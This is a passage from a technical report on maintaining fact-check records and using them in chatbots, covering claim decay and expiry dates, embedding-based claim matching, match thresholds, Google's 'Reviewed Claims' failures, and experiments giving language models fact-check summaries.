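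The next step is to mark the claims whose truth depends on the date. Searching for words such as "currently", "now" and "last year" will find some of them. It would miss the claim that people were moving to Milwaukee "in record numbers", which PolitiFact checked in 2021, so a language model or a person should review the claims the search doesn't flag.

Adding a date fixes the problem for some of these claims. In May 2017 Senator Thom Tillis's office said that "last year" was one of the deadliest ever for law enforcement officers, and PolitiFact rated this False. If the record says 2016 instead of "last year", the verdict remains correct. The developer should also keep the original wording, and someone should check the new version, because a wrong date would create a false record.

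*DEFAME* (2024), which presents a fact-checking system for text and images, suggests three ways to deal with time-sensitive claims in test sets: add dates, leave the claims out, or check before each test that the stored answers still hold. Leaving them out makes sense for a test, but a chatbot's users will ask about current prices and office-holders, so its developer needs dates and regular checks.

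### Fetching the pages again

Software should revisit each article, often in the first weeks and less often after that. PolitiFact changed its Clinton verdict within three days but took eight months to withdraw the one on Yan. The software should check the new page against the stored version for a different rating, an editor's note or a changed headline.

A fact-check page can change while its link still works. The original address of Funke's article still leads to the full text, so a simple link checker would find nothing wrong. But the headline now begins "Archived fact-check", and the note comes before everything else. Software that searched the page for a rating could still pick up "Pants on Fire" from the old text, so a person should read any page on which a note has appeared.

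If a record disappears from a feed, the developer shouldn't delete it automatically, because the publisher may have withdrawn the verdict or only changed its website. If the publisher has closed, the developer should mark its records as unmaintained and look elsewhere for a more recent fact check of the same claim. A saved copy of the article helps here, if the licence allows one.

### Carrying corrections through

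One record can have copies in a search index, a translation, a set of training questions, a test and a cache of answers. Each copy needs the record's identifier so that the developer can update all of them when the original changes. For Yan's claim, the developer would replace the Pants on Fire label with PolitiFact's current wording, add the date of the note and keep the old rating only as history. Deleting the record would be worse, because the model would then have no record that the claim is unsupported.

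A change to one record should also prompt a check of similar ones, including other publishers' records. Software can find them, but it shouldn't copy the new verdict to them, since PolitiFact reached different conclusions about similar claims on the same day.

If a model was trained on fact-check records, the developer should at least keep a list of the records used for each version and test the model on those that have since changed.

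### Setting expiry dates

Schema.org's *expires* property lets a publisher give a date after which a fact check may no longer be relevant. But in July 2026 only 1,000 to 10,000 web domains used the property for any kind of content, so few fact checks are likely to have it. Developers will mostly have to set their own dates. Nobody seems to have tested which intervals work best, so the ones below are only a starting point.

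| Kind of claim | Example | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's present post or situation | Dewhurst "currently owes" vendors money | After a month |
| Regular statistics | The unemployment rate | At the next official release |
| A crisis in progress | A TV host's claim in March 2020 that it was "the safest time to fly" | Every week until it ends |
| Unsettled science | Scientists engineered the COVID-19 virus | Every six months, and when a similar record changes |
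| Past events with a fixed date | 2016 was one of the deadliest years for police | Only when the article changes |

A model can still use an expired record to say what was true in 2014, but it needs a newer source for what is true today. Software may be able to do some of the re-checking for statistical claims. *TSVer* (2025), a test of how well models check claims against official-style data series, gives the model the date of the claim and has it select the relevant years before it reaches a verdict. Software could use the same method to compare an old claim with the latest figures.

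Developers can also measure the rate themselves instead of assuming 3%. They could draw 300 records at random, spread across ages and claim types, and have people judge whether each verdict would mislead someone today. If 15% would, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether decay is a serious problem in the collection. A larger sample of the worst claim types would show whether their expiry dates are set too late.

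## Matching a question to the right record

A current, accurate record helps only if the software matches it to the right question. Claim matching means deciding whether a question is about the same claim as an existing record. Most systems do this in stages, because carefully comparing each question with 200,000 records would take too long. A fast search picks out a few dozen candidates, and slower software then compares each one with the question.

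### From the question to a list of candidates

Suppose a user asks, "How long should I boil tap water to get the lead out?" The software first has to extract the presupposed claim, that boiling tap water removes lead, which a language model can write as a plain sentence. The sentence should keep names, places and dates, and add any needed context from earlier messages, since no search will find a record for "Does that work for well water too?"

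Social media posts can be even further from the wording of a record. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025), a report on a research competition in finding fact checks, gives the example of a German post that mocks people who believe in elections and says that a turnout below 50% would invalidate the "occupier statute". The claim in the matching record is that Germany is an occupied country.

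Rewriting also removes typing errors and slang. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) scored searches by mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right records are near the top of the results. For one small, widely used search model, adding typing errors to the claims lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.68. When GPT-4o first rewrote the claims in a standard form, the score was 0.78. The rewriting model can make mistakes, for instance by dropping a "not" or by correcting a false claim instead of preserving it.

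Next, an embedding model turns the claim into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The software has already done the same for every record, so it only has to compare the numbers, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. |a| and |b| are each the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in that list. For example, the similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical lists score 1. The software keeps the records with the highest scores, perhaps the top 30 or 50.

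General embedding models aren't designed to match claims, and training them on matched claims improves them. In *Claim2Vec*, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) trained one on 28,000 pairs of fact-checked claims with the same meaning. The average distance (1 minus similarity) between non-matching claims rose from 0.42 to 0.52, while the distance between matching claims fell slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20.

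The record with the highest score is still often the wrong one. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) found that a common embedding model ranked a correct record first for only 38.8% of social media posts, though it placed one in the top 20 for 88.5%. The 96% in the PolitiFact experiment was for easier searches that used PolitiFact's own wording. Some records kept appearing for unrelated posts. The most frequent top result was JavaScript code that had ended up in the data in place of a claim, so cleaning the records first is worthwhile.

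The software then re-ranks the candidates with a model that processes the user's claim and a record together, so it can use details that are lost when each text is converted to a separate list of numbers. Some systems use a language model for this. In the same study, the right record came first for 63.1% of posts when the small model Qwen3 8B re-ranked the candidates, but Llama 3.1 8B made almost no difference. Re-ranking can't recover a record that the first search missed, so that search should return many candidates.

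### Near-misses

The table gives invented examples of records that closely resemble a user's claim. In each case, copying the record's verdict would produce an error.

| What differs | User's claim | Record | Result of copying the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | Burglaries fell by 10% in 2025 | Burglaries fell by 10% in 2023: True | Confirms a figure nobody has checked |
| Person | Senator Jones opposed the flood bill | Senator Smith opposed the flood bill: True | Attributes Smith's vote to Jones |
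| Negation | Boiling tap water doesn't remove lead | Boiling tap water removes lead: False | Denies a true statement |
| Quotation | Boiling tap water removes lead | Clear Spring Living said boiling removes lead: True | Confirms a false claim because someone made it |

Embeddings are bad at several of these distinctions. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on numerical details in text, and they were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. They did worst on four-digit whole numbers, where they were no better than guessing. Years are usually written this way. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested 24 models and found that the similarity between the embeddings of two measurements depended heavily on how alike the measurements looked as text.

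*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) gives a medical example of the problem with negation. One embedding model scored the similarity of "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" at 0.96, but that of "Stage II cancer" and "Stage 2 cancer" at only 0.92. Any threshold low enough to match the two names for the same stage would also match the two opposite diagnoses.

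So the software needs a separate check of what the two texts assert. Choi and Ferrara (2023), in *Automated Claim Matching with Large Language Models*, use three categories from research on textual entailment. The relation is entailment if the first statement implies the second, contradiction if it implies that the second is false, and neutral if it implies neither. Entailment can hold in only one direction. "My dad got vaccinated and I just connected him to bluetooth" implies, at least by everyday reasoning, that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, but the general claim doesn't imply that anyone's father was vaccinated or connected to Bluetooth.

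Choi and Ferrara paired each of 1,225 false COVID-19 claims with the tweet that a similarity search ranked closest. Human raters judged 64.6% of the pairs to be entailments, 29.8% neutral and 5.6% contradictions, so more than a third of the tweets didn't make the claim they were paired with.

A contradiction shouldn't always rule out a match, though. Someone who asks "Boiling doesn't remove lead, does it?" needs the record on boiling and lead, and the answer should confirm that they are right. Magomere and colleagues count such a record as a correct result, and found that adding a "not" to a claim made the record harder to find. With one of the strongest embedding models, the negation had little effect on the first search but lowered the score after re-ranking by 7.6 points on a 100-point scale.

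They suspect that the re-ranking model performs poorly on edited claims. It may also be detecting the negation and ranking the record lower for that reason. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) found that models of this type generally handle negation well, while most embedding models don't. Developers can avoid the problem by having the software first check whether the record settles the user's claim, and then whether the user asserted, denied or only quoted that claim.

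Language models can make both decisions, but a shared topic often misleads them. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) had seven models judge whether fact-checked claims were relevant to posts, then read the reasoning in 420 of the wrong answers. In about 65% of these, the model had accepted a record because it was on the same topic, often COVID-19 or vaccines, or because both statements came from the same person. A prompt that makes the model compare the person, place, date and quantity one by one might prevent some of these errors.

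### Google's "Reviewed Claims"

Google made errors of this kind in public. In November 2017 it began to show panels about news publishers beside its search results. Some had a "Reviewed Claims" section, which listed fact checks of claims that the publisher had supposedly made.

In January 2018 the Daily Caller, a conservative American site, complained about a fact check that Google had attached to one of its articles. The article reported that Robert Mueller had hired a donor to Hillary Clinton. The fact check, by the Washington Post, examined Donald Trump's claim that the lawyers investigating him under Mueller were all Clinton supporters. The Post said that it had never mentioned the Daily Caller and couldn't explain how the site had ended up as the source. Google removed the fact check and told Poynter that bugs in its algorithm were to blame.

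The Federalist, another conservative site, had a similar complaint. A single sentence in one of its articles mentioned a woman's allegation that Bill Clinton had raped her when he was at Oxford. Google attached a Snopes fact check on whether the university had expelled him over the allegation, a claim the Federalist had never made.

For *‘Highly Partisan’ and ‘Blatantly Wrong’*, Lurie and Mustafaraj searched Google for 1,150 partisan or unreliable American news sites and found "Reviewed Claims" sections for 59 of them. These sections showed 221 fact checks, 171 of them unique, from ten fact-checking organisations. For 128 of the 221 (58%), neither the fact-check article nor its data mentioned the publisher that Google had attached it to.

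The audit concluded that Google was using claim-matching software, which its documentation didn't disclose. Not all of the 128 cases are errors, because fact-checkers rarely list everyone who has repeated a claim. The audit gives no error rate, but it found several fact checks that no reasonable person would consider relevant to the article.

The Mueller case is less clear-cut. The Daily Caller article named several members of Mueller's team who had given money to Democrats, and quoted a politician who doubted the team's independence. The Post's fact check explained why such donations don't prove bias, so it was useful background to the article. But Google presented it as a verdict on a claim by the Daily Caller. A chatbot could make the same mistake by telling a user that an article "has been rated false" when the record is about somebody else's statement.

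Most of the coverage was about political bias. The Daily Caller argued that Google had targeted conservative sites and spared equally partisan liberal ones such as Vox and Slate. Of the 59 sites with the section in Lurie and Mustafaraj's list, 31 are on the right, 14 are on the left and 14 are in a group for conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and fake news. There were more left-wing sites than the critics had suggested, and large conservative outlets such as National Review and the Washington Examiner didn't have the section. The researchers found no evidence that Google was trying to target conservatives.

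The feature could still have unintentionally favoured one side. Google told Poynter that the algorithm considered the ratio of fact checks to a site's coverage. It ignored the verdicts, so a site could get the section for claims that fact-checkers had rated true. Snopes wrote 113 of the 171 fact checks, so its choice of claims strongly influenced which publishers appeared. Bad matching would then have added fact checks unrelated to those publishers.

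Google suspended the section that same month, partly because of the Daily Caller's complaint, and told Poynter that it was "unable to deliver the quality we’d like for users".

### Matching across languages

Matching across languages lets a model use an English record to answer a question in Hindi, which matters most for languages with few records. In the competition that Peng and colleagues describe, the best system placed a correct record in its top ten for 96.0% of posts when the post and record were in the same language. Its success rate was 85.9% when they could be in different languages, and most of those pairs involved English.

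The 96.0% is an average over ten languages. The winning system found every record in Malay, where it had 686 claims to search. It did worst in English, with 91.6%, where it had 145,287 to search. A system that works well on a small collection may therefore get worse as the developer adds records. Polish and Turkish, which were missing from the training data, were also harder than most.

*Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of improving the search, using posts and records in 47 languages. The table shows how often one embedding model returned a correct record in its top ten results.

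| Method | All pairs | Different languages only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search alone | 79.7% | 63.2% |
| With a standard re-ranking model | 80.8% | 70.7% |
| After training on near-misses, without re-ranking | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| With re-ranking by a language model | 83.2% | 72.8% |

Every method helped more when the languages differed. For training, the team paired each post with the ten most similar records that didn't belong to it. In one such pair, both texts used words such as "abortion" and "9 months", but one was about an abortion measure in California and the other about one in Ohio. Re-ranking with a language model worked best, but one run on the test posts cost about $50.

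Language models also judge candidate records less accurately when the post and the record are in different languages. In a study of 20 languages by Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, macro F1 was about 4.5 points lower on average for these pairs. The drop was smaller for the best models. Mistral Large, with ten worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.82 within a language and 0.81 across languages. These models date from 2024, and current ones probably do better.

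Translating everything into English first often helps, especially with small models. For models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, it raised the average score within a language from 0.67 to 0.71. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested two small models with incomplete or misleading evidence. Translating from Greek and Romanian made up for only part of the models' weakness in those languages, and the researchers call translation a stopgap.

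### When most questions have no record

The search tests above measure how well a system finds a record that exists. Most questions to a chatbot have no matching record, and for these the system should return nothing. Even a small error rate on these questions can produce many wrong matches.

Suppose users ask 10,000 questions and 500 of them (5%) have a matching record. That share is close to the 4% that would result if 13% of questions contained a false claim and 30% of those claims had a record. Suppose also that the matcher finds the right record for 90% of the 500 and wrongly attaches a record to 3% of the other 9,500.

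- Right matches: 500 × 0.90 = 450
- Wrong matches: 9,500 × 0.03 = 285
- Precision: 450 / (450 + 285) = 0.61

The matcher makes the correct decision on more than 96% of all questions, but only 61% of its matches are right. Finding all 500 records would raise that precision only to 64%. Cutting wrong matches from 3% to 1% of the questions without a record would raise it to 83%. To reach 90%, the matcher could make only 50 wrong matches, about one in every 190 questions without a record.

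The same matcher would look much better in a test where half the questions had a record, with 4,500 right matches and 150 wrong ones, for a precision of 97%. Developers should therefore test the matcher on a realistic mix of questions, including many that have no record.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold is the score below which the software returns no record. A higher threshold prevents wrong matches but misses more right ones, so the best setting depends on how much harm each error does. Let W be the cost of a wrong match, M the cost of missing a right one, and p the probability that a candidate is right. Returning the record has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and withholding it has an expected cost of p × M. The software should return the record when

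p > W / (W + M)

If a wrong match does three times as much harm as a missed one, the system should use a record only when it is at least 75% likely to be the right match. If the two errors do equal harm, 50% is enough.

A similarity score has to be converted into this probability, because a wrong match can still score high. In the tests by Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, the top result nearly always scored between 0.8 and 1.0 with one embedding model and between 0.6 and 1.0 with another, though most of these top results were wrong. A threshold of 0.8 would accept almost every top result from the first model. To convert the scores, a developer can have people label a sample of matches as right or wrong, group the matches by score, and calculate the share of each group that is right. A language model's probability of answering "yes" to the final check can serve as the score, but it needs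 the same conversion.

The next table compares three hypothetical thresholds for the 10,000 questions. It gives harm in units of one missed record, so "a tenth" means a wrong match does a tenth as much harm as a miss.

| Threshold | Right matches | Wrong matches | Precision | Cost: a tenth | Cost: equal | Cost: three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 450 | 285 | 61% | 79 | 335 | 905 |
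| Medium | 400 | 95 | 81% | 110 | 195 | 385 |
| High | 300 | 19 | 94% | 202 | 219 | 257 |

The low threshold is best if a wrong match does little harm, the medium one if a wrong match and a missed one are about equally bad, and the high one if a wrong match is much worse. Going from medium to low adds 50 right matches and 190 wrong ones, so only about a fifth of the extra matches are right, well below the overall precision of 61%.

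The harm done by a wrong match or a missed record depends on the product. In a tool that suggests fact checks to a journalist, a wrong match wastes a few seconds, so a low threshold makes sense. In a chatbot, a wrong match may cause the model to deny something true, and the user may never see the record. A missed record does less harm if the model would have answered correctly without it. For medical questions, both errors can be dangerous, so the developer may do better to improve the final check than to move the threshold.

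The wrong-match rate is so low that it is hard to measure precisely. If people check the results for 2,000 questions without a record and find 20 wrong matches, the rate is 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. At the medium threshold, that margin means precision could be between about 75% and 88%. The developer should repeat the measurement after changing the embedding model or adding many records, because either can shift the scores.

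## Giving the model a record when it answers

Once the software has matched a question to a record, it can put the record in the model's prompt. The most detailed test of this method had excellent results largely because the prompts contained the answers.

### The PolitiFact experiment

DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict PolitiFact's verdicts on claims it had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The models could choose one of PolitiFact's six labels or answer "Not enough information". The standard models judged 12,275 claims. Reasoning models and models with web search cost more to run, so they judged only 6,137 of those claims. The scores below are for this smaller set.

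In the first test, each model's prompt contained only the claim and who had made it. In the second, it also included summaries of the PolitiFact articles that seemed closest to the claim. GPT-3.5 had written the summaries, and two people who compared 100 of them with the articles found no serious errors. Increasing the number of summaries from three to six or nine usually made little difference. The right summary was among the first three for 96% of claims and among the first six for 98%. The table shows macro F1 for some of the models.

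| Model | Claim only | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Three of the four reasoning models beat their standard counterparts, but only by an average of 0.06, and the fourth did slightly worse. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of both Gemini models that had it.

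The summaries improved macro F1 by 233% on average. The average is high partly because most models started from a very low score. GPT-4o with search improved by 21%, which is a better guide for a developer whose chatbot already searches the web well.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that OpenAI's search models mostly cited fact-checking sites, followed by news outlets and government pages. NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, rated nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible. The sources also leaned left, judging by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared each site on Twitter. This held when the researchers left out PolitiFact, the most cited source. The cause could be the models, the search software or the politics of the reliable outlets themselves. Adding fact-check summaries from one publisher wouldn't necessarily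 correct this, because that publisher's choice of claims may lean too.

### Copying a verdict or judging a claim

Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so when the search found the right summary, the model only had to copy the label. This is answer leakage, meaning the prompt already contains the verdict the model is supposed to predict. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) criticised the same flaw in older research. None of the datasets it surveyed had evidence both strong enough to refute the claims and free of material from existing fact checks.

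In the PolitiFact experiment, the right summary was usually the top search result, so a program with no language model could have done well by copying that result's label. Comparing the language models' scores with those of such a program would show how much the models added.

Some models had trouble even copying the label from a summary. When given nine summaries, GPT-4o gave PolitiFact's label for 86% of the claims, although the search had found the right summary for 98%. Most of the difference is probably "Not enough information" answers, because the labels GPT-4o did choose were right about 97% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, was right on only 41% of the claims when given six summaries.

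GPT-4o's good result with web search may have the same explanation, since 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim.

Researchers have to hide the verdict to test whether models can judge a claim from evidence. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) did this with 13,106 PolitiFact articles in *From Articles to Premises*. They removed the sentences that stated the verdict, then asked six models to label each claim using one of three kinds of evidence from the rest of the article. The scores are macro F1 for Llama 3.3 70B, which did best or joint best with each kind.

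| Evidence from the article | True or false | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that link to a source | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| The same sentences, rewritten to make sense on their own | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Points that a language model picked from the whole article | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Always giving the most common label would score 0.39 in the first column and 0.10 in the second. So the evidence clearly helped, but even the best five-label result is half the 0.84 that a similarly sized Llama model reached on six labels when the prompt included the verdict.

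That comparison exaggerates the effect of the verdict, because Sahitaj and colleagues' models received only about four pieces of evidence per article. The line between "Half True" and "Mostly False" also depends on PolitiFact's habits, which a model can't learn from the evidence on one claim. The score of 0.81 suggests that models can often identify which side the evidence favours, though that test excluded "Half True" claims.

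An experiment by DeVerna and colleagues shows that capable models will usually accept a verdict given in the prompt and repeat it, which is what a developer wants for claims that already have a record. The researchers also conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment can't establish this, because the prompts left the models little reasoning to do.

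Including the verdict in the prompt may also help a model choose its evidence. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to write fact-checking articles from a set of sources. With the verdict included, citation precision rose from 0.05 to 0.21 and recall from 0.14 to 0.30. But a score for how well the article matched a professional fact-checker's reasoning rose only from 0.298 to 0.311.

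### Newer models

The models in the PolitiFact experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current ones. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) comes closest, with a small test of a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence from the web.

| Evidence in the prompt | Claims judged correctly |
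|---|---|
| None | 51 of 63 |
| Passages found by a simple keyword search | 24 of 63 |
| The dataset's own reference evidence for each claim | 55 of 63 |

With so few claims, the difference between 51 and 55 could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop to 24. The prompt's instructions were the same each time, so poor evidence made a good model much worse. On 55 claims about climate, the drop was far smaller, from 69% to 60%. As models improve, they may gain less from the right fact-check record because they will get more answers right without it, but a wrong record can still make their answers much less accurate.

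The 51 correct answers may overstate how well the model would do on new claims, because it may have read about the ones it was tested on during training. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, for this kind of memory by giving it AVeriTeC claims without evidence. When they replaced the names with placeholders, the share of true claims it recognised as true fell from 42% to 13%.

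They interpret the fall as a sign that the model had been remembering how events turned out. However, removing the names can also make a claim nonsensical. The software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name, so "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a statement that an unnamed place had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. Anyone might doubt that claim, so the test probably exaggerates the role of memory.

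Evidence published after a claim can also reveal the answer. Lu and Setiawan found that a model judged 78.2% of AVeriTeC claims correctly when it was given only pages from before the claim, and 84.4% when later pages were allowed. They attribute about half of the gain to hindsight. The rest probably came from having more pages to read, since many claims had no page that certainly predated them. In a second dataset, of claims about numbers, allowing later pages made almost no difference because there were few such pages.

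*OpenFC* (2026), which trains a model to search for evidence, keeps later evidence and published verdicts out of its tests by blocking fact-checking sites, undated pages and pages from after a cut-off date, but this can't remove what the model learned in training. Blocking these pages makes sense when testing whether a model can judge a claim that nobody has checked. A chatbot in use should have access to every record that exists when the user asks, so a developer testing how well it uses records should include them in the test.

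### Claims less than a day old

A record can't help during the hours before a fact-checker publishes one. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, built RealTiCheck for this period. It searches the web, uses language models to decide whether each page supports the claim, and combines the results into one answer. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers hired by the team judged 174 claims less than 24 hours old, and the team compared their verdicts with the system's.

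The operator sets how much of the evidence must support a claim before the system calls it supported. With a threshold of 25%, the F1 for supported claims was 0.83. At 75%, the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of the claims the system called supported. Where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the F1 reached 0.87.

These scores aren't directly comparable to the 0.90 from the PolitiFact experiment, because RealTiCheck chooses between two answers instead of six and the F1 covers only one of them. If 70% of the claims were supported, a system that called every claim supported would have an F1 of 0.82. RealTiCheck's macro F1 of 0.81 on existing test sets is a fairer comparison, though it is also for two answers. Still, the trial is a better guide to how a system performs on breaking news, since the fact-checkers had only the evidence available at the time and few of the claims could have had a published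 verdict.

Better evidence made a large difference here too. Using only mainstream news improved macro F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%.

A chatbot could use a system like this for questions without a record, but it should present the result as its own assessment, not as a fact-checker's verdict. Once a fact check is published, the chatbot should use that instead. Some commercial chatbots already seem to do this, since Full Fact found that several corrected their answers after it published its articles.

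### Chatbots built on fact-check archives

Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking outlet, has run a chatbot called Fátima since 2019. At first it searched the outlet's archive for keywords and replied with a link. In November 2023 Aos Fatos launched FátimaGPT, which picks out the most relevant paragraphs from the archive, puts them in a prompt for an OpenAI model, and gives the user a written answer with its sources. It also shows the articles' dates, because some of the information may be old.

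In its own evaluation of the first few weeks, the outlet rated 94% of the chatbot's answers adequate and 6% insufficient, meaning the archive had the answer but the chatbot didn't give it. The outlet's director of innovation told Nieman Lab that there were no factual mistakes (*This Brazilian fact-checking org uses a ChatGPT-esque bot to answer reader questions*, 2024).

Pessôa Neto and Bomfim (2024) ran an outside test of FátimaGPT, described in *Essa informação é verdadeira ou não, Fátima?* They asked it about 46 claims from that year's floods in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. The claims came from Lupa, another fact-checking agency, which had rated 41 of them false. For eight claims, FátimaGPT replied that it had no information. It also failed to understand some questions however the researchers reworded them, often because the rumour had spread only as a picture or video.

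The mistake concerned the Mauá Wall, a flood barrier in Porto Alegre. Lupa had checked a claim that the water had reached the top of the wall and rated it false. FátimaGPT called the claim true and cited an Aos Fatos article about a 2020 video from Mexico of animals being swept away, which people had shared as footage of the Brazilian floods. The article didn't mention the wall or the water level in Porto Alegre.

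One error in 46 is weak evidence of how often the chatbot is wrong. The true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 11%. The test was also harder than the outlet's own, because it used another agency's claims during a disaster. But a wrong answer about a flood barrier, given under a fact-checker's name, could put someone in danger.

Snopes has a similar chatbot, FactBot, which uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer questions using Snopes articles. If the articles don't contain enough information, FactBot tells the user so and logs the question, and Snopes staff can use the log to find subjects to cover. *Snopes.com integrates a generative AI FactBot to improve user interactions*, an account by Cal Poly DxHub, the university team that helped build FactBot, gives no accuracy figures.

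At a fact-checkers' conference in June 2024, Cristina Tardáguila, a former deputy director of the IFCN, proposed a "super chatbot" that would draw on many organisations' fact checks. Nearly 50 organisations backed the idea, 何 reported in *【Global Fact 11】生成式AI助力 打造更強查證聊天機器人* for the Taiwan FactCheck Center. A shared archive would have had a fact check for every question in the flood test, since Lupa had published one on each claim. The archive would also mix rating scales, so the chatbot would have to name the publisher behind each verdict.

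### Questions without a record

A chatbot with access to fact checks may mislead users when it finds none. It might tell someone that fact-checkers have found nothing wrong with a rumour that nobody has checked, or it might reject every claim it can't confirm.

DeVerna and colleagues told their models to answer "Not enough information" if none of the summaries was relevant, but the models often gave a verdict when the right summary was missing and declined to give one when it was there. These errors hardly affected their scores, because with six summaries the right one was missing for only about 120 of the 6,137 claims. Most questions to a general chatbot have no fact-check record, so the weakness would matter much more there.

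The software, not the model, should therefore decide whether there is a match, using a tested threshold. If there is no match, the prompt should contain no fact checks or instructions about them, and the model can answer as usual, with a web search if it has one. If the user asks whether anyone has checked the claim, the chatbot can say that it found no fact check as of that day.

A chatbot also shouldn't translate RealTiCheck's "does not support" label as "false". RealTiCheck's only other label is "supports", so "does not support" can include true claims that have little coverage yet. *OpenFC* has a separate "not enough information" label, which it says "does not imply the claim is false".

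Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking project in Taiwan, has a chatbot that uses a language model to point out what looks suspicious in a rumour and suggest ways to check it, which is more useful to users than a refusal.

To test for this error, a developer can take a few hundred questions and remove the matching records from the store. An answer fails if it still reports a verdict or treats the lack of one as confirmation of the claim.

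### Records about a related claim

Even good matching software sometimes returns the wrong record, so the answering model should check that the record's person, place and date match the claim before using it. For the flood claim, checking whether the cited article mentioned the Mauá Wall would have caught the error.

A related record can still be useful as background. If a user asks whether boiling removes pesticides from tap water, Fact Desk's article on lead doesn't answer the question. The chatbot can explain that the fact check found boiling doesn't remove lead, but that it didn't cover pesticides.

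The model also needs the dates of the claim and the evidence. In *CAAFC*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) gave three models the claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" masks didn't protect the public from the coronavirus, along with a 2021 report that officials had since reversed this guidance. All three models called the claim false. The researchers treat the dataset's original "true" label as out of date, but the reversal doesn't change what he said earlier.

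### Repeating the false claim

The record states the false claim, and the article usually repeats it, often near the top. A chatbot that picks the paragraphs most similar to a question, as FátimaGPT does, may pick only the one that quotes the rumour and present the rumour as the fact-checker's finding.

Software can prevent much of this by attaching the publisher, date and verdict to every passage. Instead of "Boiling tap water removes lead", the prompt would contain "On 11 March 2024 Fact Desk rated this claim False: boiling tap water removes lead." The prompt then includes the verdict even if it contains only one paragraph of the article.

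The instructions should also tell the model to begin with the correct information. If a user asks how long to boil tap water to get the lead out, "At least ten minutes, although Fact Desk disputes this" is a bad answer. A better one begins, "Boiling doesn't remove lead. Some of the water evaporates and the lead stays behind." A second model can compare the draft with the record and send the draft back if it still implies that boiling works.

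### Losing the nuance

A fact-checker interviewed for *Show Me the Work* complained that one-word labels "make reality much simpler than it is". A chatbot simplifies further if it just answers "no" when the rating is "Half True".

Models can copy such labels well enough. In the PolitiFact experiment, GPT-4o with search and six summaries correctly labelled 97% of the "Half True" claims. It did worst on "Pants on Fire" claims, labelling only 64% correctly. It probably called most of the rest "False", which hardly matters to a user. The risk is greater when a chatbot answers in its own words, particularly if the user wants a yes or no.

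The prompt should therefore include the publisher's exact label and its explanation, and tell the model to say which part of the claim is right. For the mayor who boasted about a 10% fall in burglaries, a good answer would be that burglaries did fall by 10% last year but had doubled over the previous two years. If two publishers rated the claim differently, the model can report both verdicts and explain what each publisher examined.

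The label belongs in the prompt even when the whole article is there. Without the label, the best of Sahitaj and colleagues' models scored 0.81 when choosing between true and false but only 0.42 when choosing among five labels, so a model that has to infer the degree of truth will often get it wrong.

### Label, summary or full article

No published experiment seems to give the same models the verdict alone, a summary and the full article for the same claims. The table shows what a model could do with each in the boiling-water example.

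| Material in the prompt | What the model can tell the user | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and verdict | That Fact Desk rated the claim False | The model invents a reason |
| Summary with verdict | The main reason: lead doesn't evaporate | The summary leaves out a qualification |
| Full article with verdict | Also what to do instead, and who the experts were | The model overlooks the verdict or picks up the quoted rumour |

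A full article isn't always enough for a weaker model. In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) gave older models the complete fact-check article, including the verdict, for about 1,000 claims. The best of them, Llama 3 70B, had an F1 of about 0.9 for false claims but did much worse on true ones, where its scores started just above 0.6.

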